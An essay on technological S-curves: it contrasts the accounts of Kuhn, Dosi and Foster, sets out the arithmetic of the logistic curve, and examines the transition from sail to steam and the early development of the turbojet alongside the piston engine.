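# Technological paradigms and successive S-curves in the history of innovation

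## Three accounts of progress that slows and restarts: Kuhn, Dosi and Foster

Historians and economists of innovation often describe progress in a technology as a series of S-curves. An S-curve plots performance against time or research effort. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then flattens at a level called the technology's ceiling. In this account, further improvement has to come from a different technology with a higher ceiling, which begins a new curve. Steamships replaced sailing ships in this way, and jet engines replaced piston engines in aircraft.

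Most of the vocabulary for describing progress that slows and restarts comes from three writers. Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist turned historian, wrote about scientific theories. The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi applied Kuhn's scheme to technology in 1982, and in 1986 Richard Foster, a management consultant at McKinsey, gave managers a diagram of performance against effort. The three disagree about what counts as progress and what sets off a change, although people tend to cite them together. Their disagreement matters for forecasting a technology that is still improving, as artificial intelligence is now.

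### Kuhn's cycle

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued against the textbook image of science as a growing stockpile of facts. His central term, "paradigm", primarily meant a scientific achievement so widely recognised that a community takes its problems and solutions as models. Newton's *Opticks* was a paradigm for eighteenth-century physicists. Because they believed light was a stream of particles, they looked for the pressure those particles should exert on solid bodies.

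Before a field has a paradigm, work in it is scattered. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters, and rival schools kept going back over the fundamentals. Benjamin Franklin's theory ended most of this, largely because it explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Electricians could now take the basics for granted, build special equipment and study selected effects in detail. Kuhn called this kind of research normal science, by which he meant solving puzzles within an accepted framework without questioning it.

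Kuhn thought normal science moves fast because scientists don't question its basic assumptions. He compared it to a factory, where retooling is expensive and a sensible manufacturer puts it off for as long as the existing tools do the job.

An anomaly, in Kuhn's sense, is a result that the paradigm gave scientists no reason to expect. Scientists resolve most anomalies through ordinary work, but not all of them. The nearest that *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* comes to describing a flattening curve is perhaps its account of late Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the earth at the centre of the universe. Astronomers could always remove a particular discrepancy by adjusting the system's compounded circles. But over the centuries the system's complexity grew far faster than its accuracy, and an error corrected in one place was likely to turn up in another.

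When enough such failures pile up, the field enters a crisis, usually marked by many competing versions of the old theory. The phlogiston theory, for example, held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, and by the early 1770s it had nearly as many versions as there were chemists working on gases. A revolution follows when an incompatible new paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn argued that scientists abandon a failing paradigm only when they have another to replace it.

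Kuhn offered a rough timetable. In two of the book's three main examples, Lavoisier's oxygen chemistry and Einstein's relativity, the breakdown came no more than a decade or two before the new theory. Copernicus was the exception, which Kuhn attributed to pressures from outside astronomy. Three examples chosen to illustrate a thesis are weak evidence for a timetable, but the claim is specific enough to check against other cases.

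Critics objected to the word "paradigm". One of them, Margaret Masterman, was a sympathetic reader who discussed Kuhn's work at a London colloquium described in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. She indexed the book and found at least twenty-two different uses of the word. If a paradigm can be a law, a textbook, an instrument or a world view, then any change can count as a change of paradigm, and no counterexample can refute the theory.

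In a postscript to the 1970 second edition, Kuhn replied that most of the twenty-two uses of "paradigm" were inconsistencies of style that careful editing would remove, leaving two meanings. The first is everything that the members of a scientific community share, including formulas such as f = ma, preferred models and analogies, values such as accuracy, and worked examples. Kuhn proposed calling this the "disciplinary matrix". The second is the worked examples alone, which Kuhn renamed "exemplars", such as the inclined-plane and conical-pendulum problems that teach physics students what a solution looks like. Kuhn thought this narrower meaning was the deeper one, because people learn to see new problems as variants of old ones without having a rule for it.

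In the postscript, Kuhn also called crisis the "usual prelude" to a revolution and no longer a precondition for it, and he accepted that a new instrument or law from one specialty can bring on a crisis in another. He now allowed for smaller revolutions, which might take place within a community of fewer than twenty-five people and look like routine progress to everybody else.

This last point makes it hard to measure regime length, meaning how long one approach stays dominant, in years or in cumulative research effort. A historian who looks closely enough will divide one long regime into many short ones, so any figure for the typical life of a paradigm depends on the level of detail chosen beforehand.

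### Dosi's paradigms and trajectories

Economists around 1980 had two standard explanations of technical change: demand-pull, in which buyers' needs prompt inventions, and technology-push, in which science produces inventions and the market takes what it gets. The STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of Dosi's paper of the same name, criticizes demand-pull for treating progress as a choice among existing technologies and technology-push for leaving out economic activity.

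Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, looked to the philosophy of science for a way between them. Dosi defines a technological paradigm as a model and pattern for solving selected technological problems, based on selected principles from the natural sciences and selected material technologies. This selection determines which problems engineers work on and which they ignore.

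Dosi clearly drew on Kuhn. He also drew on Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who recast Kuhn's paradigms as "research programmes" that guide researchers toward some lines of work and away from others. The American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had written of "natural trajectories", paths along which a technology seems to improve under its own momentum, and had described markets and other institutions as an environment that selects among innovations. Dosi combined these ideas, and defined a technological trajectory as the path of step-by-step improvement that engineers follow within a paradigm, the counterpart of Kuhn's normal science.

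Selection among paradigms happens mainly at the start, when several may be scientifically possible. Which one engineers take up depends on economic and institutional forces: what firms expect to earn, what public agencies fund, and what the armed forces will buy. Once a paradigm is established, the direction of progress depends more on the paradigm's own logic and less on demand, though demand can still speed progress up or slow it down.

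Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, restated these ideas in a form that is easier to test. They wrote that paradigms often include a basic template for the product, which engineers then refine for decades. Progress in aircraft, for example, shows regular patterns in a few basic attributes, such as wing loading, take-off weight, speed and range. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. They argued that, to a first approximation, such patterns should hold whatever the market conditions and break mainly when the underlying knowledge changes.

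That is a bolder claim than anything Kuhn said about rates of progress, and Dosi and colleagues conceded that whether it is true is an empirical question. The STEPS Centre notes that Dosi had no mathematical model to predict which paradigm would win, and that he warned the analogy between science and technology might be tenuous. Kuhn had already pointed to one reason for caution about the analogy. Scientists are the only judges of one another's work, whereas technology, like medicine and law, exists mainly to meet a need outside the profession, so engineers can be content with their paradigm and still lose their customers.

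### Foster's curve and the case of tyre cord

Foster's book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986) put this kind of story on a graph, with the performance of a technology on the vertical axis and the cumulative effort that people have put into improving it on the horizontal one. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Technology*, explain the shape as follows. Early effort goes into exploration. Researchers try things, many of which fail, and measured performance hardly moves although knowledge is building up. Then they begin to exploit what they have learned, and each further unit of effort buys a large improvement. Finally they use up what that knowledge can yield, or run into physical or architectural limits, and the curve flattens. (Foster thought that sailing ships had met a limit of this kind in their speed.)

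One of Foster's worked examples was tyre cord, the layer of strong fibre inside the rubber that holds a tyre in shape and carries the load. It is a good example because the cord's job stayed roughly the same while its material changed several times. According to Utires, a tyre seller, cotton was the only fibre in American tyres until rayon was introduced in 1938. Nylon went into military tyres in 1942 and became available to ordinary motorists in 1947. Polyester came later, and the review *Polyester fiber* lists tyre cord among the material's newer and faster-growing uses.

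When Time reported on the first rayon-cord tyres for passenger cars, it said the temperature inside a tyre at speed could reach 220°F, enough to bake cotton cord and wear out the whole tyre. Rayon gets stronger as it warms, up to about 175°F, and at 200°F it had about 45 per cent more tensile strength than cotton. The manufacturers charged more for rayon tyres and claimed that four layers of rayon were as sturdy as six of cotton.

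Rayon was much stronger than cotton at running temperature, but whether it gave more strength for the money is less obvious. A crossover, the moment when a successor first outperforms the older technology, can therefore be identified only for a particular measure and use. Nylon is an even better example. Time's *Industry Rescue for Rayon* describes a period when carmakers still fitted rayon tyres to all their new cars, although nylon had been on public sale for years, because nylon tyres thumped for a while after standing and drivers thought something was wrong with the car. The rayon producers did not expect to hold nylon off forever.

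A Foster curve plots a technology's performance against the money and labour invested in it, so these dates alone are not enough to draw one for each fibre. If the last few million dollars spent on rayon added only a little strength, while the same sum would have improved nylon or polyester much more, then rayon's makers were spending in the wrong place, even if their sales were healthy. Foster advised managers to track how much improvement each additional dollar produces and to be ready to switch technologies before the market forces them to.

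A firm on the new curve can still fail. In a later interview with Consulting Magazine, Foster estimated that of every hundred attackers, about thirty-five run out of resources, another thirty-five enter too late, and most of the rest cannot carry out their plans, which leaves six. He called these proportions surprisingly consistent across railways, cars, electric power and chemicals, but did not give the underlying counts.

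The deeper difficulty for Gans and colleagues is that people's choices about when to stop exploring and start exploiting explain the shape of the curve, even though it looks like a fact about the technology. They compare two electric-car companies that bet on lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place took the existing batteries largely as they were and built stations where drivers could swap them. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla began with an expensive sports car, kept working on the batteries, and had a mainstream saloon on sale by 2018. The two firms traced very different curves with the same technology in the same years. For Gans and colleagues, a technology's S-curve marks out a range of outcomes, and strategy determines which of them a firm gets.

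That does not remove ceilings, since no strategy will make cotton behave like nylon at 200°F, but it does mean that a flat stretch in the data has at least two possible causes. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part I* (1992), part of Clayton Christensen's work on disk drives, adds a third, which is that engineers may stop making progress because someone has forecast that they will.

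### The arithmetic of the curve

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

P = L / (1 + exp(−k(E − E0)))

Here P is performance and E is cumulative effort. L is the ceiling, k sets how steeply the curve climbs, and E0 is the amount of effort at which performance reaches half the ceiling. The slope of the curve, which is the absolute gain in performance per unit of effort, works out as

slope = kP(1 − P/L)

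The slope is the product of two opposed tendencies. The factor P grows as the technology improves, because each advance gives engineers more to build on. The factor (1 − P/L) is the fraction of the ceiling still unused, and it shrinks. Early on the first dominates, later the second. They balance at P = L/2, the inflection point, where absolute gains stop rising and begin to fall. (Management writers sometimes use "inflection point" for the place where the steep climb begins, as Gans and colleagues do. In the mathematics it is where the climb starts to ease off.)

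Dividing the slope by P gives the percentage gain per unit of effort, k(1 − P/L). With a ceiling of 100 and k equal to 1, the numbers are these:

| Performance P | Absolute gain per unit of effort | Percentage gain per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |

These are instantaneous rates. Because the curve steepens, a full unit of effort raises performance from 10 to about 23.

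The two right-hand columns show that returns to effort rise from 9 to 25 and then fall back to 9 in absolute terms, but fall from the start in percentage terms. The familiar claim that returns first rise and then fall is therefore true of a logistic curve only in absolute units. While absolute returns are still rising, an observer who tracks them can report that a laboratory's progress is accelerating, while another who tracks percentage improvement at the same laboratory reports that the technology is nearing exhaustion.

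A successor technology might have the same k and a ceiling of 400. At a performance of 90, the old technology gains 9 points (10%) per unit of effort, while the new one gains about 70 points (77.5%) once it reaches that level. A reset is this rise in returns to effort when research moves to a new approach with a higher ceiling.

But a successor seldom starts at 90. Suppose it starts at 10, when the old technology has already reached 90. Its absolute gain is then 9.75 per unit of effort, hardly better than the old technology's 9, and its performance is far worse. Anyone who compares the two on absolute returns will see little reason to switch. If the old technology stands still, the new one needs about 2.4 units of effort to catch up. If the old one receives the same effort as the new one, it rises to 99 and delays the crossover only slightly, to roughly 2.6 units. The envelope curve, which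 traces the best performance any technology offers at each date, follows the old technology up to the crossover and the new one after it.

Rapid percentage improvement in a young technology is poor evidence that its ceiling is higher, because percentage gains are large when performance starts from a low base. At a performance of 10, the successor improves by 97.5 per cent per unit of effort, compared with the old technology's 10 per cent, but a successor with the same ceiling as the old technology, 100, would still improve by 90 per cent at that point. A fair comparison is between returns at equal performance, which nobody can make directly until the successor has caught up. The alternative is to estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to early data, which is prone to large errors.

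### Effort, time and adoption

Writers on S-curves are careless about the horizontal axis. The Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve*, a teaching text, labels it "effort" and explains that this could be time, investment or something similar. Time and investment are interchangeable here only if the rate of effort is constant, which it usually is not in a growing industry.

At the inflection point of the first curve, performance is 50. If researchers put in one unit of effort a year from there, performance rises by 23 points in the first year and 15 in the second. If they put in two units in the second year instead, it rises by 23 points and then 22, so progress looks almost steady when plotted against time, even though each unit of effort still adds less than the one before. Conversely, if an industry cuts its research budget, its curve will flatten against time even when performance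 is far from its ceiling.

Moore's law describes steady exponential growth over time. This growth can continue at a constant percentage per year even as each unit of research effort yields a smaller percentage gain, provided that effort grows fast enough to compensate. The length of a regime also depends on whether it is measured in years or in research effort. A regime that spans three units of research lasts three years at one unit a year, but only two years if one unit is done in the first year and two in the second.

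A different S-curve plots sales or users on the vertical axis. *The “S‐Curve”*, a marketing paper, treats the curve as the growth phase of a product's life cycle and recommends it for timing recruitment, capital needs and promotion. This curve flattens when the product runs out of new buyers, even if performance is still improving quickly. It can also keep rising long after performance has stalled, as latecomers buy a mature product. Sales and measured performance clearly diverged in tyres, because nylon's market share depended on a thump that tensile strength tests would not detect.

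### Where the three accounts disagree

Foster's diagram works only if both curves share a vertical axis, but Kuhn doubted that rival paradigms have a common measure. He argued that a scientific revolution changes the standards along with the theory, so that the work before it and the work after it are often "incommensurable". Chemists who believed in phlogiston could explain why metals resemble one another far more than their ores do. Chemists lost that explanation after Lavoisier, and for much of the nineteenth century they did not count the loss as a failure, because chemistry was no longer expected to explain the qualities of substances. A graph of problems solved would therefore depend on which period's list of problems it used.

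Kuhn's position is less extreme than its reputation. In the postscript, he maintains that later theories are better than earlier ones at solving puzzles, and that an uncommitted observer could usually tell which of two theories came later from the accuracy of their predictions and the number of problems they solve. Progress can therefore be plotted in hindsight, but he denied that scientists in the middle of a revolution have a neutral scale that settles the choice between theories.

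Technology is an easier case because a buyer can choose a stronger tyre without first accepting a theory of matter. Dosi's trajectories run through several measurable attributes at once, which seems the most realistic of the three treatments, since an aircraft can gain speed and lose range. But two technologies may cross over on one attribute years before they do on another, or never cross on some, so the date of the succession depends on which attribute their users cared about.

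The three accounts also differ on what starts a successor. In Kuhn's account, people usually consider an alternative only after the old approach stops solving its own problems. Dosi gives a larger role to new science and the institutions that fund it. Foster urged managers to switch while the old technology was still improving, which makes sense only if someone can predict its limit before reaching it. Each account implies a different order of events, which can be checked against dated cases.

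The Copernican revolution, Kuhn's favourite case, fits Foster's graph badly. Aristarchus proposed a sun-centred astronomy in the third century BC but won almost no support because, in Kuhn's view, the earth-centred system then had no problems that his proposal would have solved. When Copernicus revived the idea some eighteen centuries later, his system was neither simpler nor more accurate than Ptolemy's, so a graph of accuracy would have shown no advantage at first. Astronomers considered it because they had lost confidence in Ptolemy's system.

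## Sail and steam: a successor that began worse and won route by route

The steamship, like Copernicus's astronomy, began with no advantage on the measure that mattered most. For a shipowner carrying grain or cotton across an ocean, that was the cost of moving a ton of cargo one mile. Sail remained cheaper on the longest voyages until about 1895, when steamers had already been in use for most of a century. Steamers took over one trade at a time, so the crossover has no single date.

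Sail was still improving when steam arrived. In *Speed Under Sail, 1750-1830* (2017), Kelly and Ó Gráda used daily log entries from British naval and East India Company ships to compare speeds in winds of the same strength. In moderate to strong winds, the ships of the late 1820s sailed nearly a third faster than those of 1750. Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar found that losses on oceanic routes halved between the 1780s and the 1820s. Merchants saw less of this progress than the navy did. In *Ocean Freight Rates and Productivity, 1740–1913* (1988), Harley found that British freight rates fell only modestly before 1850, then rapidly as metal steamships came into use.

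Steam started where wind was least useful. *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2022) describes engineers trying steam on rivers and lakes, then in ferries and tugs, and working out designs for mail ships and liners by trial and error. They could do this without anyone first concluding that sail was failing, a step that Kuhn's account would lead one to expect.

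### Coal, cargo and distance

A steamer carries its own fuel, and every ton of coal on board takes the place of a ton of paying cargo. The coal needed for a voyage is roughly

coal = (coal per horsepower-hour) × horsepower × (distance ÷ speed)

so it grows in proportion to distance. According to *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*, a steamer built in 1855 needed about 40 per cent of its cargo space for coal to cross the Atlantic. That probably describes a fast ship. Coal burned per mile rises with roughly the square of the speed, and a slow cargo steamer would have lost much less. A sailing ship lost nothing.

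Coaling stations did little to help steamers compete for bulk cargoes, as the economic historian Knick Harley explained in a chapter of Fischer and Panting's *Change and Adaptation in Maritime History* (1985). Until late in the century British coal could compete with local coal in most of the world, so a steamer refuelling abroad was often buying coal that another ship had brought from Britain. The owner paid to transport the coal whether his own ship carried it or another did. Early long-distance steam also created work for sail, because the ship that brought the coal was often a sailing ship. *The Collier Problem* quotes an estimate that P&O, a British steamship line, needed 170 sailing colliers to supply 50 steamers.

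Burning less coal did help. In the late 1850s marine engines used about five pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. By Harley's figures this fell to about 3.5 pounds by the mid-1860s and then to 2.1 with the compound engine, which expands the same steam in two cylinders in turn. Triple-expansion engines, which add a third stage, had reduced it to 1.5 pounds by 1890. With a triple-expansion engine of the same power, and at the same speed, the ship that lost 40 per cent of its space in 1855 would have lost 12 per cent.

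Harley used cost calculations and the actual mix of ships on each route to work out when steam could compete for bulk cargo.

| Approximate date | Trade | Distance in miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Northern Europe | 500 |
| 1865 | Mediterranean fruit and cotton | up to 3,000 |
| 1870 | North Atlantic grain | 3,000 |
| 1870 | Bombay, through the Suez Canal | 6,200 |
| 1875 | New Orleans cotton | 5,000 |
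| 1880 | Calcutta, through the Suez Canal | 8,200 |
| 1895 | Grain and ore from the American west coast | 13,500 |

The break-even distance grew 27-fold in forty years, while coal use per horsepower fell by only about 70 per cent. Both figures can be true because a steamer's cost per ton-mile rose only slightly on longer voyages. For the early 1870s, Harley put the cost of moving a million tons of cargo one mile by steamer at £100 on a voyage of 1,000 miles, £111 on one of 5,000 and £115 on one of 10,000. He estimated the cost by sail at about that time at £106, which puts the break-even distance a little above 3,000 miles. If sailing costs had then stayed the same, cutting the steamer's costs by only another 8 per cent would have made it competitive at 10,000 miles.

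Costs therefore changed gradually, but on a given long route, sail held on for decades and then lost to steam within a few years.

Steam engines were improving more slowly, in percentage terms, by the time steamships were taking the longest routes from sail. Coal use per horsepower had fallen by about 30 per cent in the decade to the mid-1860s. Scientific American Supplement's *A Review Of Marine Engineering During The Past Decade* recorded a fall of 17 per cent, from 1.83 pounds in 1881 to 1.52 about ten years later, although engineers had doubled the working pressure of the steam.

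The Bombay entry in the table reflects the Suez Canal more than improvements in engines. The canal, which opened at the end of 1869, shortened the voyage from Britain to Bombay from about 11,500 miles to 6,200, and sailing ships could hardly use it. This gave steamers a bulk trade twice as long as any they had managed before. Fuel economy mattered more over the extra distance, so owners then adopted the compound engine almost universally. The shipowner Alfred Holt had already taken a risk on economical steamers for the East, and *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) credits his success partly to the timing of the canal. Sailing ships still made up about a third of the tonnage arriving in Britain from Bombay and Sindh throughout the 1870s.

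### Different cargoes, different dates

Bulk cargo was the last trade to switch to steam on most routes, because its owners cared least about speed. Steamers first crossed the Atlantic from east to west in 1838, and for two decades they carried mainly mail, valuable goods and cabin passengers. Emigrants kept travelling by sail for longer. Hatton (2025), citing earlier work, reports in *Migration to Australia, the Transition from Sail to Steam* that steamers carried 1 per cent of passengers arriving at New York in 1852, 45 per cent in 1864 and 97 per cent in 1873.

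The same change came nearly two decades later on the route to Australia. Only 0.4 per cent of passengers to Queensland travelled by steamship in the 1870s, compared with 75 per cent in the 1880s. Ships going round the Cape of Good Hope faced 6,000 miles without a coaling station. The Suez Canal helped less on this route than on the route to India, because it shortened the voyage by only about 500 nautical miles and ships had to pay a toll for each passenger.

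Between 1852 and 1875, 24 shipping lines planned or started steam services to Australia, and 17 of them lasted less than five years. Their backers lost money even though they were right about which technology would win, as Foster later said of attackers in general. The great exception was Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Britain*, the most successful steamer on the route for two decades, which carried nearly 16,000 passengers to Australia in 32 voyages. Its owners had bought it for a fraction of its original cost after it ran aground, and they refitted it in stages until it was in effect a sailing ship with an auxiliary engine.

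Kaukiainen's *Coal and Canvas* (2004) points out that the gain from switching to steam depended above all on wages and the cost of capital in the owner's country, so owners from different countries could reasonably choose differently on the same route.

Sailing ships also stayed in service long after it stopped making sense to build new ones. Harley estimated that capital made up a third or more of the long-run cost of shipping. Someone ordering a new ship has to count that cost, but an existing owner can ignore it and keep sailing as long as freight revenue covers wages and repairs. Because ships last around twenty years, steam can overtake sail in new construction well before it does in the working fleet.

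Wooden ships stayed competitive partly because the people building them had few other jobs to go to. In Maine, shipbuilding wages were about the same in 1880 as in 1850, while wages elsewhere in the United States rose by about half. Low wages helped keep the ships' price down, which would look like technical progress on a graph of cost against time.

### What steam did to travel times

Steamers became faster than sailing ships long before they became cheaper. The best evidence is *From Sail to Steam*, a draft study of Barcelona by Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau (2025). It uses records of nearly 70,000 voyages that ended at the port between 1795 and 1915, taken from every fifth year of shipping news in a local paper, the *Diario de Barcelona*. The first steamer in the sample arrived in 1825, after an eleven-day voyage from Gibraltar with three stops. Steamers made up nearly half of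 the traffic by the 1870s and more than 80 per cent by 1910.

Average speed rose from about 2 knots to 7.5 knots over the period. Almost all of the increase came from steamers replacing sailing ships, since sailing speeds into Barcelona hardly changed. An industry average like this can rise smoothly even when one of the technologies in it does not improve.

To isolate the effect of steam, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues first ran ordinary regressions that compared steam and sail voyages from the same port, controlling for month and year. Some versions also compared shipmasters with the same surname, to allow for family differences in skill. In every version, steam cut travel time by about 70 per cent. But owners may have put steamers on the routes where speed paid best, and those voyages might have been quick anyway.

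They addressed this with an instrumental variable, something that makes a voyage more likely to be by steam but does not otherwise affect how long it takes. They used the distance to the port of departure combined with the year. As engines came to burn less coal, steamers spread from short routes to long ones, whatever the merchants on a given route wanted. A distant port was therefore unlikely to send a steamer in 1845 but fairly likely to send one in 1880. Using only the part of the switch to steam that distance and year predicted, they estimated that steam cut travel time by 61 per cent.

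The lower figure, 61 per cent, is more credible, but it assumes that nothing else shortened long voyages more than short ones over the same years. Better sailing ships on the longer routes could have done so, which would make the figure somewhat too high. The distances are also approximate, because the calculation uses the shortest path by sea rather than the course a sailing ship would have taken for the wind.

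Speed mattered even to owners whose cargo was not urgent. A faster ship makes more voyages a year, which spreads its purchase price and crew's wages over more cargo. In Harley's cost model for about 1872, which Galofré-Vilà and colleagues reproduce, a steamer on a 1,000-mile voyage cost more than a sailing ship if it travelled at 5 knots, but less if it travelled at 6 or 7. Regularity explains less of steam's success than people usually suppose. At most of the Barcelona ports with both kinds of ship, steamers' travel times varied more, relative to their average, than those of sailing ships.

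### The sailing-ship effect

Sailing ships kept getting larger and cheaper to run after steam had become a serious rival, and some writers have argued that the rivalry was the cause. In 1935 S. C. Gilfillan, an American sociologist of invention, attributed the sailing ship's late improvement partly to the steamer. In 1967 W. H. Ward gave the name "sailing-ship effect" to this alleged burst of improvement in an old technology when a new one threatens it. If the effect is real, it makes forecasting harder, because the old technology's curve may turn upward again just when forecasters expect it to flatten.

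Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, lists Foster among the writers who treated the sailing ship effect as an important source of innovation. Howells re-examined two supposedly exemplary cases and found the effect in neither. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, studied the ships themselves using quantitative evidence and a systematic review of maritime history. The paper concludes that builders modernised merchant sailing ships before the steamship was an effective competitor, so the effect is missing from the case it was named after.

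The idea still has defenders. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2021), in *The “Sailing-ship Effect” as a Technological Principle*, define it as improvement that people intentionally seek in an old technology as a new one emerges. This definition is useful because it excludes late improvements in sailing ships unless somebody made them in response to steam.

Harley's breakdown of freight rates suggests that most of the late improvement had other causes. Between 1873 and 1890, the rate for grain carried from San Francisco under sail fell by 4.3 per cent a year, compared with 5.7 per cent for steam cargoes from Bombay. Cheaper ships contributed 1.2 percentage points of sail's 4.3, larger ships 0.9, and other cheaper supplies 0.7. Lighter hulls and smaller crews contributed 0.4 each, and 0.7 remained unexplained. Ships became cheaper and lighter largely because metalworking and shipbuilding improved,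 and British yards built both steamers and iron sailing ships. Only the saving in crew came mainly from changes to the rigging, with some help from wire rope. Sail would have had most of these gains even if nobody had been trying to rescue it, which is close to what Gilfillan originally said.

Damásio and Mendonça used the average tonnage of British sailing ships and steamers from 1865 to 1914 to test whether the two technologies influenced each other. They first used a linear test to see whether growth in the size of one kind of ship helped to predict growth in the other a year later, allowing for changes in GDP. This test showed no influence in either direction.

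They then tried a non-linear test. They sorted each year's growth into five bands, from very slow to very fast, and estimated how the bands in one year affected the odds of each band in the next. This time, steam's past growth helped to predict both its own growth and sail's, whereas sail's past growth did not reliably predict either.

That result supports something narrower than the sailing-ship effect. The test detects dependence, whether positive or negative, so a year of rapid growth in steamers could have been followed by a poor one for sail. Average tonnage also rises when owners scrap their small ships, even without any invention. And if the yards tried new hull materials and framing methods on steamers first, sailing ships would improve after steamers did, even if nobody felt threatened by steam.

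The claim that influence ran only one way is weaker still. The estimate for sail's effect on steam was 7.07 (standard error 4.03), which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the estimate for steam's effect on itself was 7.89 (standard error 3.72), which narrowly passes. With fifty years of data, that difference is weak evidence that one effect exists and the other does not.

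### Did physics cap the speed of sail?

Foster's view that sailing ships had reached a physical limit in speed has some basis. A hull pushes up waves as it moves, and the resistance climbs steeply once those waves are as long as the hull. By a common rule of thumb, this happens when the speed in knots reaches 1.34 times the square root of the waterline length in feet, or about 16 knots for a 150-foot ship.

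Merchant ships normally sailed much slower than that. Kelly and Ó Gráda noted that the ships of 1750 to 1830 were too slow for the limit to matter, and estimated that an East India Company ship in a fresh breeze averaged about 4.5 knots in 1750 and 5.8 by 1829. The waves hold back steamers too, but an engine can push harder against them, and iron allowed much longer hulls. By 1909–13 the crossing from Liverpool to New York took eight days, an average of about 16.5 knots.

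Wind limited sailing ships more tightly. In a calm a sailing ship stops, and in a strong wind its crew has to take in sail or risk capsizing. Better hulls and routes still eased this limit. Kelly and Ó Gráda attribute much of the gain in speed before 1830 to stronger, more watertight hulls, which could safely carry more sail in the same wind. Later, larger iron hulls and routes further south into stronger winds helped cut the emigrant voyage to Australia under sail from around four months in 1840 to less than three in 1880.

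The flat sailing speeds at Barcelona come from much smaller vessels, averaging 47 tons in 1825 and 175 in 1915, mostly on short European routes. A graph of those speeds would show sail at its ceiling, although on the Australian run it was still improving decades after steam had taken over the short routes. Sail lost because steam's costs fell faster. On the San Francisco run, sail's costs were still falling steeply in the years before steamers undercut it.

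## From piston engine to turbojet: a successor begun before the old engine failed

The inventors of the turbojet may have been responding to a calculated limit on the propeller, whereas the engineers who put steam engines into river boats were not responding to any such limit on sail. A turbojet compresses incoming air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas backwards through a turbine that drives the compressor. Work on the turbojet began around 1930, when piston engines were improving fast and no air force or airline yet flew fast enough to need anything else.

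The historian Edward Constant tried to explain this timing in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) by distinguishing functional failure from presumptive anomaly. In a functional failure, a technology no longer meets the demands people make on it, so engineers must look for something else. In a presumptive anomaly, the technology still works well, but scientific theory implies that it will fail under some future conditions or that a radically different system would do much better. Unlike Kuhn's anomalies, which scientists have already observed, a presumptive anomaly is a prediction, so it could start a search while the old technology was still on the steep part of its curve. Budrass (2018), in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, calls the piston-engined aircraft a striking example.

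### Thin air and fast propellers

In 1928 Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force cadet, argued in a term thesis that very fast aircraft would have to fly very high. Drag is proportional to air density times the square of speed. At about 40,000 feet the air is a quarter as dense as at sea level, so an aircraft could fly twice as fast there against the same drag. Its wings would still hold it up, because lift depends on density and speed in the same way.

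Engine power limited how fast aircraft could fly at high altitude. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so flying twice as fast against the same drag takes twice the power. But where the air is about a quarter as dense as at sea level, a plain piston engine takes in about a quarter as much air and produces roughly a quarter of its sea-level power, or about an eighth of what it needs. A supercharger, which pumps extra air into the cylinders, can make up much of the loss but adds weight and complexity.

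The propeller had a separate problem. Its tips move forward with the aircraft as well as round, so that

tip speed = √(rotational speed² + flight speed²)

The tips of a ten-foot propeller turning 1,400 times a minute rotate at 500 mph. They move through the air at 583 mph when the aircraft flies at 300 mph, and at 707 mph when it flies at 500. Sound travels at only about 660 mph in the cold air above 36,000 feet. Near that speed, a blade's drag rises sharply and its lift falls, which wastes more of the engine's power. Designers can gear the propeller to turn more slowly, but they cannot remove the part of the tip speed that comes from the aircraft's forward motion.

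Engineers knew early that propellers lose efficiency at high speed. Ackroyd (2003), in *The United Kingdom's contributions to the development of aeronautics Part 4*, cites British experiments from 1919 and American ones from 1920 on fast propeller tips. By 1930, according to Budrass, research on supersonic flow had suggested that ordinary wings would lose efficiency at high speed too.

### Two engines improving at once

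In 1926 Alan Griffith, a British government scientist, worked out a theory of turbines that treated each blade as a small wing. Griffith wanted to use a turbine to drive a propeller. Whittle decided to do without the propeller and took the idea to the Air Ministry, where Griffith advised that no available material could stand the heat and that the engine would burn too much fuel. Whittle applied for a patent anyway on 16 January 1930. HistoryNet, whose account strongly favors Whittle, reports that the ministry did not classify the invention as secret, and that the patent lapsed in 1935 because neither the ministry nor Whittle would or could pay to renew it.

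Hans von Ohain, a physics student at Göttingen, began thinking about jet propulsion in 1933. The aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel hired him in 1936, the same year Whittle and two former RAF pilots founded a small company, Power Jets. Both inventors had test engines running in 1937. On 27 August 1939, von Ohain's engine powered the Heinkel He 178 on the first flight by a turbojet aircraft.

| Period | Turbojet | Piston engine |
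|---|---|---|
| 1925–30 | Griffith's theory (1926), Whittle's thesis (1928) and patent application (1930) | Under 350 horsepower in 1925 |
| 1937–39 | First test engines (1937); He 178 flies with about 1,000 pounds of thrust (1939) | Daimler-Benz plans a 2,350-horsepower engine (1938) |
| 1941–45 | Britain's Gloster E.28/39 flies (1941); British Meteor and German Me 262 fighters enter service (1944) | Over 3,500 horsepower by 1945 |
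| 1952–58 | Comet (1952) and Boeing 707 (1958) begin airline service | Douglas DC-7 airliner enters service with 3,250-horsepower engines (1953) |

Meher-Homji reports in *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* that piston power rose tenfold between 1925 and 1945, and classes the rise as normal technology because it involved no sudden step. If the growth was steady, it ran at about 12 per cent a year, and power rose more than fivefold after Whittle applied for his turbojet patent. A plot of horsepower against time in 1930 would have shown no reason to look for a successor.

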